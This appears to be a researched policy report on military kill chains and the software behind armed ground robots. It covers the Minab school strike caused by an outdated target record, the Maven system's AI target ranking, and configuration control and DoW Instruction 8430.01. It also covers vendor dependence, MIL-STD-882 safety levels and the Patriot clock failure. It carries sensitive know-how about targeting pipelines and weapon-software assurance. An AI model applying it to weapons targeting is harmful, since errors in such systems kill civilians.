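On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack used no ground robots, but it is relevant to them because the mistake was in the target record, and strikes that start with a robot's report also depend on target records.

The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers (Aydogan, 2026).

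UN investigators concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, so target location error does not seem to explain what happened. The missiles hit the right coordinates, but the record of what the building was used for was about ten years out of date.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Straight Arrow News reported that satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, but that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The school also had a website, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings.

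US target data still classified the site of a deadly school strike in Iran as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). A more automated replacement, MARS, is already in use but years behind schedule, so MIDB remains the authoritative source. MIDB also holds the no-strike lists of places that forces must not attack, so comparing a target with those lists is not an independent check on MIDB.

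#### The analyst's note

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database. Over the following years people reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

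It is unclear how explicit the note was. People familiar with the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the note described changes at the site. The newspaper also cites an earlier New York Times report that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. If the note mentioned a school, that should have been enough to suspend the target, while a mention of a new wall would have called for a closer look.

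#### The warnings that commanders reportedly set aside

Other warnings did reach the targeting system. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* recounts CNN's earlier finding that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one on the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

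Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, according to Aydogan's summary of CNN's reporting. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and didn't reach every fixed site before the war began. That order suits the aim of hitting dangerous weapons before they move, but it meant that the oldest information was about buildings, where civilians are likely to be.

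These warnings were about the age of the records. The analyst's remarks about the site were still in the other tool, so a commander may have seen only that the school's record was old, like many others on the list. This would help explain the decision to go ahead, although the information would be no safer to use.

#### Maven's part

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff choose and prioritise targets. The Minab site was entered into Maven under its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. According to Military Times, Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by strategic importance. Even a sensible ranking can include a school if the record describes the school as a naval base.

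Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take staff hours. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times. Officials said that some staff at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Those staff expected it to flag old information and inconsistencies, although it is unclear why they expected this.

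Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government had primary responsibility for data quality, but said that users often form their own understanding of what such tools do. If that happened here, Centcom staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it had to provide.

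Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reflects the view of several former officials, who are right about the origin of the error because people maintained the database. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also points out that public reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose the school. But Maven may have made the error harder to catch by leaving people less time to notice it. The size of this effect is uncertain, because reviewers had missed the error for years when they were in no hurry.

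#### Checks that might have caught it

Centcom could order target vetting, an optional step in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it before the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". The newspaper reported that Centcom did vet targets before the war. However, military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had requested a detailed comparison of old and new satellite images, and without one, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the old classification.

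The Pentagon had also cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. The team did not review the Minab site, partly because planners had not involved it. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. A review would have included mapping the civilian surroundings, but it is unclear whether that would have raised doubts about this building.

### What has been reported and what is official

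Most of what is known about the causes of the Minab strike comes from anonymous officials. An Air Force general from outside Centcom submitted the Pentagon's investigation in April 2026, but it was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Several news organisations have given similar accounts, but they may share some sources.

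The main official findings on the public record come from a UN fact-finding mission that reported on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the United States had acted recklessly by not confirming that the building was a military objective. The White House and State Department rejected the report.

Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the UN mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The accounts from US officials do not include this detail. If the mission is right, the strike may have resulted from a newer error as well as the old database entry, and better upkeep of the database might not have prevented it.

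| Point | Who says so | Official US position |
|---|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Anonymous officials and the UN mission | The government has not directly accepted responsibility |
| The target data were out of date | Anonymous officials and the UN mission | President Trump called this possible; no findings published |
| A 2019 note stayed in an unconnected tool | Anonymous people familiar with the inquiry | No public finding |
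| Commanders set aside warnings about old data | CNN's anonymous sources | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Anonymous officials involved in the inquiry | No public finding |
| The US acted recklessly | The UN mission | Rejected |

The outdated record is the best supported explanation. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) reported it within two weeks of the strike, citing people briefed on the preliminary findings, and anyone can check the satellite images. The claims about commanders' motives and staff's trust in Maven are plausible, but outsiders can't check them without the interviews and system records.

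### Safeguards and their cost in time

#### Error bounds

If every position comes with an error bound, a crew or its software can reject any position that is too imprecise for the weapon. Attaching the bound takes almost no time, but improving an imprecise position can be slow. A UGV that drives 500 metres to get a second view needs nearly two minutes at 10 miles per hour, the average speed of DARPA's vehicles at Fort Irwin. An object moving at 5 metres per second could travel more than 500 metres in that time. A second sensor already in place would provide the second view much sooner.

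#### Expiry times

An expiry time stops people from using a position that is too old. Suppose a weapon needs the target to be within 50 metres of the reported position, which is already off by 18 metres. A target moving at 5 metres per second could cover the remaining 32 metres in about six seconds. A person can hardly review and approve an attack that quickly, so the sensor has to keep tracking the target and sending updates, or someone has to find the target again before the strike.

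A building's recorded identity should expire unless new evidence confirms it. A reviewer who approves the same old image again learns nothing about the building's current use, but the new review date makes the record look current. Something like this may have happened at Minab, where reviewers reviewed the building several times and targeting officials reportedly used seven-year-old imagery.

Keeping thousands of target records current takes a lot of work. When the United States set out to refresh several thousand North Korean targets in 2017, updating the critical information took more than a year, even with new satellite imagery. If a military sets short expiry times without paying for more analysts, many records will expire before anyone can update them.

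#### Independent confirmation

A second sensor can greatly reduce false alerts. Suppose another detector, as accurate as the first, checks all 1,094 alerts from the earlier example. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 real targets and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, raising the share of correct alerts from 9% to 90%. However, the two detectors together would miss about 10% of real targets, up from 5%.

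Checking one detector against another only works if they make different mistakes. Two cameras running the same model may both mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle, in which case the second adds very little. A drone's view from above, or a radar's measurement of the object, would be a better check. If a drone has to fly two kilometres at 15 metres per second to get that view, the check takes more than two minutes.

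For buildings, an automated comparison with a public map could provide an independent check with little effort. Targeting experts have suggested using sites such as Google Maps to flag anomalies for a person to review, and the Pentagon introduced a similar AI project in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. Palantir's new function is less independent if it uses only the military's own intelligence, because several old records can match each other and still be out of date. Public maps can also be wrong, so they are mainly useful for showing which records need a closer look.

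#### Warnings that block progress

Commanders in a hurry can dismiss an ordinary warning, but a blocking warning stops a nomination until someone supplies new evidence or a named person overrides the warning and gives a reason. The warning also has to reach the right record. Such a system would have had to attach the 2019 note automatically to the Minab site's entry in MIDB and suspend the site as a target. Connecting the tools takes years, but using them adds almost no time for a commander on the day of an attack.

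Delays occur when many targets have warnings. Much of the information behind the opening strikes on Iran was reportedly more than ten years old, so blocking every outdated record could have delayed the campaign by weeks or forced planners to use a much shorter list. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A list of 1,000 targets would contain about one wrong target on average, even if 99.9% of its records were right.

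Planners could limit the delay by having the software block only the most dangerous combinations, such as an old record for a building in a populated area, and give a warning for lesser problems. If the software blocks too much, people will probably get used to overriding it, and a dangerous override will be hard to tell from a routine one.

Delay also does less harm with some targets than with others. A missile launcher may move while someone checks it, but the building in Minab had been there for years. The deadline in February came from the plan to hit Iran's forces before they could respond. Planners could have left the building off the first day's list while someone looked at a recent photograph.

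## What software runs in the chain, and how are changes to it controlled?

A kill chain with ground robots runs on roughly six layers of software, from the code that turns the wheels to the program that aims the gun. Several companies may supply these layers, and a change to any of them can alter what the robot reports or what the weapon hits. To control those changes, an army needs a configuration baseline, the approved combination of code, models, settings and data that a system should be running, and a way to check each machine against it.

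| Layer | What it does | A change that would alter behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle control | Turns commands into steering, throttle and braking | A new limit on turning at speed |
| Driving autonomy | Reads the terrain and picks a path | A retrained terrain model |
| Perception models | Detect, label and track objects | A lower score for flagging an object |
| Maps and mission settings | Define where the robot may go and what it looks for | A boundary moved by a kilometre |
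| Command applications | Merge, rank and display reports, and carry orders | A new rule for matching two reports |
| Fire control | Aims the weapon and fires it on a valid order | A new correction for wind or range |

Overland AI, the Seattle company whose vehicles drove at Fort Knox, sells several of these layers. Its OverDrive software drives the vehicle. Its SPARK kit adds sensors and the electronic controls that let software drive a vehicle, and soldiers assign tasks through an interface called OverWatch, according to Army Recognition's *Overland AI to develop autonomous infantry squad vehicles*.

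The weapons are separate products from the vehicles that carry them. Overland AI (2026) reports that at an exercise in Morocco in spring 2026, one of its vehicles gave covering fire from a CROWS, a remotely operated weapon station, while another cleared a wire obstacle. OKDiario reported that the vehicles at Fort Knox carried single-use attack drones made by Anduril. Each company can test its own product thoroughly and still miss a fault that appears only when the products exchange data.

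### Why settings and weights need the same control as code

A perception model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Retraining replaces the weights but may leave the program code unchanged. Someone who reviews only code changes could therefore miss a new error, such as the robot labelling tractors as armoured vehicles.

Thresholds are even easier to change. Suppose a detector flags objects that score at least 0.8, and it flags 40 a day. If another 200 score between 0.6 and 0.8, lowering the threshold to 0.6 gives the operator 240 images a day to judge. At 30 seconds each, the daily work grows from 20 minutes to two hours, and the operator will probably start to hurry.

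Geographic limits are also numbers. If someone types a boundary as 48.52 degrees north instead of 48.51, it moves about 1.1 kilometres, which could put a village inside the area where the robot looks for targets.

A DARPA team had a harmless version of this problem at Fort Hood, Texas, when its heavy RACER vehicle first towed a trailer. Stuart Young, who manages RACER, told Janes that the team had to adjust the vehicle's control parameters to keep it and the trailer from flipping over. The right settings depended on what the vehicle was towing, so a baseline for such a vehicle has to include its payload.

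Settings can be put under the same control without every change taking as long. A commander may need to move a boundary within minutes, which is too little time for a test campaign. One solution is to test a range of settings in advance and let soldiers choose within it, while the software records who changed what. A setting outside the range would need new approval.

### One change, from request to field

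If soldiers notice that their robots' detector keeps labelling tractors as armoured vehicles, they send a request with the images, times and model version. Engineers check whether the model is causing the errors, since a dirty lens or a badly chosen threshold could produce similar ones. The person responsible for the baseline then decides whether to change it.

The developers add several thousand labelled pictures of tractors and retrain the model. Somebody else does the **review**. Nobody can judge a model by reading millions of weights, so the reviewer checks the new pictures, their labels and the training settings, and relies on testing for the rest.

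An automated **build** then assembles the code, weights and settings into one package and records everything that went into it. For **signing**, software calculates a hash of the package, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit. An authorised signer signs the hash with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature before it accepts the package. A valid signature shows who released the package and that it hasn't changed since, but not whether the model is good.

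**Testing** has to cover more than tractors, because the new model might cut false alarms on tractors from 30 in 100 to five but miss nine armoured vehicles in 100 where the old one missed five. Testers also need to run it on a real robot alongside the other layers. It is hard to decide how much of the old testing to repeat. **Approval** then falls to a named official, who must decide whether the drop in false alarms justifies missing more armoured vehicles.

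**Installation** takes longer on a robot in the field than on a phone. Sending a 500-megabyte package over a one-megabit-per-second radio link takes more than an hour, so robots on a mission will probably get it when they return. It also makes sense to update a few robots first and watch how they behave.

The next step is to **confirm** what each robot is running. Each robot should report the fingerprints of the software and settings it has loaded, and staff should compare them with the baseline. A log showing that headquarters sent an update is poor evidence, because the robot may have rejected the update or restarted with the old version.

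If the new model performs badly, the unit needs a **rollback** to the previous baseline. The unit has to restore the old settings along with the old model, because a threshold that suits one model's scores may be far too low for another's. Operators need a warning that the tractor problem will return. Rollback doesn't correct target records that the bad version has already produced, so staff have to find and check those separately.

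### When two robots run different versions

Suppose the update has reached one of two UGVs when both see the same tractor, each from about 2,000 metres.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 4.1 (old) | 4.2 (new) |
| Probability of armoured vehicle | 82% | 30% |
| Probability of tractor | 18% | 70% |

Software at headquarters might treat the two reports as independent evidence and combine them. If it considers both labels equally likely beforehand, the odds of an armoured vehicle are (0.82/0.18) × (0.30/0.70), or about 2 to 1, a probability of 66%. If the unit nominates anything above 60%, it will nominate the tractor as a target. The unit installed version 4.2 because 4.1 gets tractors wrong, so robot A's report should count for very little.

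The software could also fail to merge the reports. With a typical location error of 18 metres each, the two positions would typically differ by about 25 metres. Because the labels also differ, the software might treat the reports as two objects and display an armoured vehicle beside a tractor.

Having each robot send only its armoured-vehicle detections above 50% would be worse. Robot B would send nothing, so headquarters would receive a single high-confidence report with no sign that another robot's result differed.

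If each report named the model version that produced it, staff or software could give less weight to version 4.1 on tractors, but they would also need to know how the two versions differ.

The number of possible mismatches grows quickly. If each of the six layers exists in two versions across a fleet, there are 64 possible combinations, and the army has probably tested only a few of them.

### What DoW Instruction 8430.01 requires

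The main new US rule on such changes is Department of War (DoW) Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026). Department of War is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the instruction on 31 August 2026 and that it took effect on 8 September.

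#### Scope

The instruction applies across the department and covers software, including firmware, operating systems, applications and cloud services, throughout its life. It therefore covers both a robot's vehicle-control code and a headquarters targeting program.

However, it excludes software that the department develops with its budgets for research, advanced technology and prototypes, until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. The exclusion probably covers DARPA's RACER work for now, and it may cover some Army prototypes. The instruction doesn't define operational use, so there is some doubt about whether the exclusion still covers a prototype that soldiers borrow for months of exercises.

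#### Evidence, SBOMs and provenance

The instruction allows software to operate on the department's networks and systems only if it has machine-readable evidence of what it contains, how developers built it and how secure it is. The chief information officer sets the evidence formats separately.

One part of the evidence is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. It has to include outside components and their dependencies, and it should state any gaps. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used image-processing library, staff can search the SBOMs to find every robot that uses the library.

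That search would be impractical by hand. A typical defence system can contain thousands of components from many vendors, according to *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper by Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) from the Munich research institute fortiss. An SBOM only lists the software's components, so even a complete one doesn't show that the detector can recognise a tractor.

The instruction also requires provenance for software, which covers where it came from and how developers built it, and pedigree, which is a chain of custody that staff can check cryptographically. With both, staff can trace the package on a robot back to the source that reviewers approved and confirm that nobody has tampered with it since.

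Testing is supposed to continue throughout the software's life, with automated checks on every code change as far as practical. Even with these checks, developers must schedule periodic independent government tests of cyber defences. The instruction requires developers to address safety and rollback, among other things, but doesn't detail how rollback should work.

#### Code written by AI

The instruction encourages developers to use AI and treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". This code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code, and developers remain fully accountable for it. At a minimum, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function.

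Much will depend on which functions count as safety-critical. Fire control clearly should. A rule for merging two reports can create a target, as the tractor example shows, even though it looks like ordinary data handling.

The amount of code also makes changes hard to review. A reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour needs more than 30 hours for a 10,000-line change, which an AI system could write in far less time. Human approval could easily become a formality unless developers keep changes small or limit how much of the code is safety-critical.

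#### Records of models and datasets

Developers must also record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". This most naturally refers to AI that writes or tests code, so it may not cover the detector inside a robot. The instruction's definition of software doesn't mention model weights either. But the requirement could be read more broadly, because the stated purpose includes tracing "AI-driven components".

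Another paragraph, which more clearly covers the detector, requires the department to set measurable performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, verify them before deployment and monitor them during use. The Army would therefore have to measure how well the detector works, but it is less clear that the Army must record the exact weights and training images used for each version.

#### What it leaves to other rules

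The instruction refers to separate rules for most testing methods. It doesn't mention detection thresholds or geographic limits, and it doesn't cite MIL-STD-882, the department's standard practice for system safety, or Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. According to the Department of Defense, that directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. A robot's software could have all the evidence required by 8430.01 and still not have permission to select targets.

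Parts of the department can also apply for an exception. The instruction directs them to a web portal but gives no criteria for granting exceptions.

Some of the remaining gaps predate the instruction. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) applied the department's planning rules to an imaginary AI targeting program and an ordinary flight-planning program. The rules were generally adequate for the flight planner. For the targeting program, they gave explicit guidance on testing but only partial guidance on data, security and traceability, upkeep, and human oversight. A single analyst made these ratings, so another expert might have rated the guidance differently.

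The study found that no rule clearly required a record linking the training data, weights, software build and settings of each release. Without such a record, investigators might be unable to tell whether a targeting error came from bad data, a changed model or an attack. The rules also lacked clear triggers for retraining or reauthorising a model, so a program office could treat a new model as a routine update. The later Instruction 8430.01 improves the records of software builds but doesn't clearly close either gap.

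### How fast should updates be?

The wars in Ukraine and Gaza are the strongest argument for fast updates. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a study DARPA requested, concluded that rapid changes to the software in drones, command systems and logistics had been critical to success there. A detector can become much less useful within days if the enemy starts covering vehicles with a new kind of netting.

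Security flaws are just as urgent. Attackers target internet-facing commercial software every day, so vendors learn about its weaknesses quickly. Military software may run for years before an enemy attacks it, and according to the study, simple bugs can survive until combat. An army that needs months to install a fix would have to fight with a known weakness.

The main argument against releasing software quickly is that test results apply only to the version tested. If a full field trial takes six weeks and the developers release a new version every week, the robots will be six versions ahead of the tested one when the results arrive. Frequent releases also create more mixed fleets, because some robots always miss an update.

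Sofia and colleagues call the mismatch between decades-old platforms and rapidly changing software the "lifecycle paradox". A system certified in 2025 might have to run AI models trained on data from 2040. They propose incremental certification, in which a change to one module requires reassessing only the safety arguments it affects. This approach isn't yet an established method for defence, and their roadmap schedules a demonstration for 2027–2029. It also suits ordinary code better than retrained models, because retraining a model on tractors can change how it responds to trucks.

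The National Academies study treats speed and assurance as largely complementary, since clear interfaces and automated tests help with both. This is convincing for faults that a computer can find in minutes, but less so for trials that need soldiers, bad weather and muddy hillsides, because automation will not make it possible to run those every week.

A sensible compromise is to update the layers at different rates. Maps could change daily and detectors whenever a new version passes a fixed set of tests, while fire control would rarely change except to fix a serious flaw. This only works if the interfaces between layers stay stable. Otherwise, a map update could disrupt fire control.

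### The US Army turns to outside software

For years the US Army developed its own driving software, the Robotic Technology Kernel, as a common base for its ground robots. It also tried outside suppliers, and in 2023 it signed three agreements for software to drive its planned Robotic Combat Vehicle, according to the Army's *Army selects four companies for Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes*. Overland AI's contract for that vehicle was worth $18.6 million.

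In 2024, Major General Glenn Dean, who then ran the Army's ground combat programmes, said that industry was "nowhere near where people think" in off-road autonomy, as quoted in Military Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast track self driving squad vehicle* (2025).

In August 2025, Lieutenant General Robert Rasch said that the Army was negotiating for commercial software to run two platoons of existing robots, and called this a decision to move away from a purely government solution. Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025) reported delays and growing doubts about the Army's own software. Each robot needed up to four operators, and Rasch wanted one operator to control four robots. Soldiers were due to use the upgraded robots at a training centre between October and December 2026.

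Later that month the Army awarded about $15.5 million to Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI to automate its infantry squad vehicles, with soldiers due to evaluate the prototypes in May 2026 (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). The three companies use different approaches, according to Military Embedded Systems. The Army has since chosen a fourth company, Carnegie Robotics, to provide autonomy for its heavy logistics trucks (Defense Daily, *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*).

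Competition gives the Army a choice, and Dean's warning suggests that relying on any one company would have been risky. But if the Army fields several of these products, vehicles that look identical could drive differently and need separate baselines, tests and updates.

### Dependence on vendors

The Army can own a robot without owning the software that makes it useful. Defence Blog's *Overland AI showcases drone-ready combat vehicle* reports that, after a 2025 exercise, the 20th Engineer Brigade kept a small transport robot that Overland AI had converted to drive itself, while the company provided field support and a software licence. This arrangement is reasonable for an experiment, but for a fleet in wartime, the Army would need to know what happens if the licence ends or the company fails.

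Who can change the software depends largely on data rights, the legal rights to use, change and share software and data. Instruction 8430.01 requires enough rights to operate, maintain, modify and secure software over the long term. It ranks unlimited rights first and rights for government purposes second. Even with a detector's weights, another company may be unable to retrain it without the training images, their labels and the test sets. The Army would then have to return to the original vendor for every correction.

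The National Academies study recommends that contracts also guarantee support for a system's whole expected life, with agreed terms for fixing security flaws. A start-up would find this hard to guarantee, since the vehicle may well still be in service after the company has closed.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how a supplier with no formal authority can affect military decisions by updating a model in a way that changes the errors it makes, restricting certain uses or withdrawing the service. The main example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that became public in 2026. The Pentagon treated the company as a supply-chain risk after they disagreed about limits on using its models, especially for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Wei and Shu are concerned that a military may discover its dependence on a supplier only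 when the two disagree. They take no side on the limits themselves.

One proposal is for the state to own the software that assigns tasks to models, checks and logs the results, and controls approval, with commercial models as replaceable parts. All models would deliver results in a common format. The military could also stay on a chosen version, or return to an earlier one, whatever the supplier preferred. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment showing how easily a real targeting system could switch models.

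Even with a common format, switching to another detector would probably be difficult. The new detector's scores may not match the old one's, so engineers would have to revisit the thresholds, the merging rules and much of the testing. They might connect the replacement in an afternoon and then need weeks to find out whether it identifies tractors reliably. An army that wants a usable alternative would have to test a second model before it needs one, and keep paying to update both.

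## How reliable must the code be, and how can that be shown?

How reliable a robot's software must be depends on how much harm a fault could cause and whether anything could prevent that harm in time. Ordinary testing may be enough for a fault that would only damage the robot. Unintended shots must be so rare that no practical number of trials could show the software is reliable enough, so engineers also rely on simulation, mathematical proof and a written argument that the evidence is sufficient.

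### How MIL-STD-882 sets the demand

US forces assess such faults with the system safety standard MIL-STD-882. The current edition, the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), amends the 2012 text. Slides published in 2024 by NDIA, a US defence industry association, reported 62 gaps in the standard and plans for a new edition, 882F, if officials approved one. There is no sign yet that 882F has been published.

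Engineers can estimate how often a brake valve will fail by counting past failures of similar valves. But software doesn't wear out, and a bug can stay hidden until the right conditions trigger it. *MIL-STD-882E* therefore doesn't rely on a failure probability for software. According to slides from a 2018 NDIA conference, safety analysts often go further and assume a software failure probability of 1.

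The standard instead combines two ratings into a level from 1 to 5, with level 1 the most demanding. The first rating is the severity of the worst accident a fault could cause. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, critical if it could cause permanent partial disability or cost at least $1 million, and marginal if it could cause an injury that keeps someone off work or cost at least $100,000. Anything less harmful is negligible. The second rating is how much control the software has.

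| Control given to the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acts alone, with no chance for anyone or anything to step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Acts alone, but an independent safeguard has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Needs a person or another system to complete the command, and has independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Only supplies information, and nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
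| 5. Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Level 2 drops the code analysis, and level 3 drops the design analysis as well. Level 4 requires only safety testing, and level 5 requires nothing. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) states that software with more control over hazardous functions needs more effort to assure.

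If a programme skips level 1 work, its manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal acceptance of high risk, so these levels don't ban poorly checked software. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the standard does little to define which safeguards suit which level of risk, and proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard.

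### A wrong turn and an unintended shot

If a route planner drives a robot into a ditch with nobody nearby and causes $500,000 of damage, the accident counts as marginal. If a separate system could have braked in time, the planner is in control category 2 and needs level 3 work.

An unintended fire command is much worse. The bullet leaves the barrel before anyone can react, which puts the software in category 1, and it could kill someone, which makes the severity catastrophic. The software therefore needs level 1 work.

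If soldiers walk beside the robot, a wrong turn could crush one of them, so the route planner needs level 1 work even with the separate brake.

Requiring human approval can reduce the work required on fire control software. Software that cannot complete a shot without a person, and that has independent backups, falls into category 3 and needs only level 2 work, which doesn't include analysing the code. This makes sense if the person's action physically closes the firing circuit. But if the approval is just a message that the same software reads, a bug could bypass it, and the software belongs in category 1.

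It is less clear how the standard applies to target detection. The standard defines an accident as unintentional harm, which may not cover a deliberate strike on a misidentified target. If the definition does cover such a strike, the detector supplies safety-critical information, and category 3 assumes several independent checks on such information. An operator who sees only one cropped image from the robot's own camera, as at Fort Knox, has very little to check the detection against.

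If engineers keep fire control separate from driving software, a crash in the driving software can't spread to the gun, and testers don't have to repeat all their work on the gun when the driving software changes. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls this code isolation and recommends thorough tests for changes to critical modules and limited tests for changes to other modules. Isolation costs more at the start and works best with a modular design.

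This can greatly reduce review time. Suppose the fire-control program has 5,000 lines of code and the driving software has two million. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 17 hours for the fire-control program and more than three years of full-time work for the driving software.

Separate programs can still depend on the same data. If the gun uses the vehicle's heading to aim, a navigation error will move the aim point even if the fire-control code is perfect. Engineers therefore have to check everything the navigation and fire-control programs share, including power, clocks and position data.

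### How many clean trials are enough?

If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial every ten minutes, day and night |
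|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 57 years |

The last row matters because *MIL-STD-882E* generally uses "improbable" only for accidents with a probability below one in a million. Even a fault that occurred once in 10,000 missions would happen about three times a month at Ukraine's October 2026 pace of about 31,000 robot missions a month.

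If one trial fails, testers would need about 47,000 trials, instead of 30,000, to show a failure rate below one in 10,000. If engineers fix the fault, the count strictly speaking starts again, because the earlier trials tested different software.

Retraining a detector also restarts its trial count, though the old trials may still be good evidence about a separate fire-control program that the change can't affect. The 30,000 trials take seven months, while Sofia and colleagues put AI model updates on a timescale of hours.

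The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Driving up the same dry hill 30,000 times would reveal almost nothing about driving in mud. Ten conditions, such as light, slope and rain, with ten settings each make ten billion combinations. The Department of Defense guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations. Testers cannot try them all, but they can choose a varied sample.

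### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Testing can miss a fault if nobody tests the system the way soldiers later use it. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a US Patriot air-defence battery failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile approaching Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The missile hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report from the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

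After the radar detected a missile, software predicted where it would appear next and searched only that region, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer converted to seconds using only 24 binary digits. One-tenth has no exact binary form, just as one-third has no exact decimal form. The conversion therefore lost about a millionth of a second for every second the system had been running.

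This error was harmless at first, but after 100 hours it had grown to 0.3433 seconds. GAO calculated that the range gate would then be 687 metres off, although the Scud speed given elsewhere in its report, 3,750 miles per hour, implies a shift of about 575 metres. The system would lose a Scud once the shift reached about 137 metres, after some 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

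The Army had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft, and expected it to move every few hours. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in one place and ran for days. US commanders chose not to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Patriot project office received their data, which showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

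Because the shift grew steadily, Army officials could easily have calculated that it would reach 50%, the point of failure, after 20 hours. According to GAO, they didn't do this calculation and assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for that long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

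The corrected software took ten days to transport in wartime and reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so a message telling crews to restart every few hours could have prevented the tracking failure, though the Patriot might still have missed the Scud.

The Army later ran an endurance test to look for other problems caused by long running times. Ground robots need such tests too, because an afternoon trial could miss a fault that builds up slowly. ARX's Gereon, for example, stood ready for more than 48 hours in Kenya.

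### Simulation and bad conditions

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials. A thousand simulated robots running ten-minute trials in parallel finish 30,000 trials in five hours, but the resulting failure rate applies only to the simulated world. If the simulated mud is firmer than real mud, a robot could pass every trial and still get stuck in a field.

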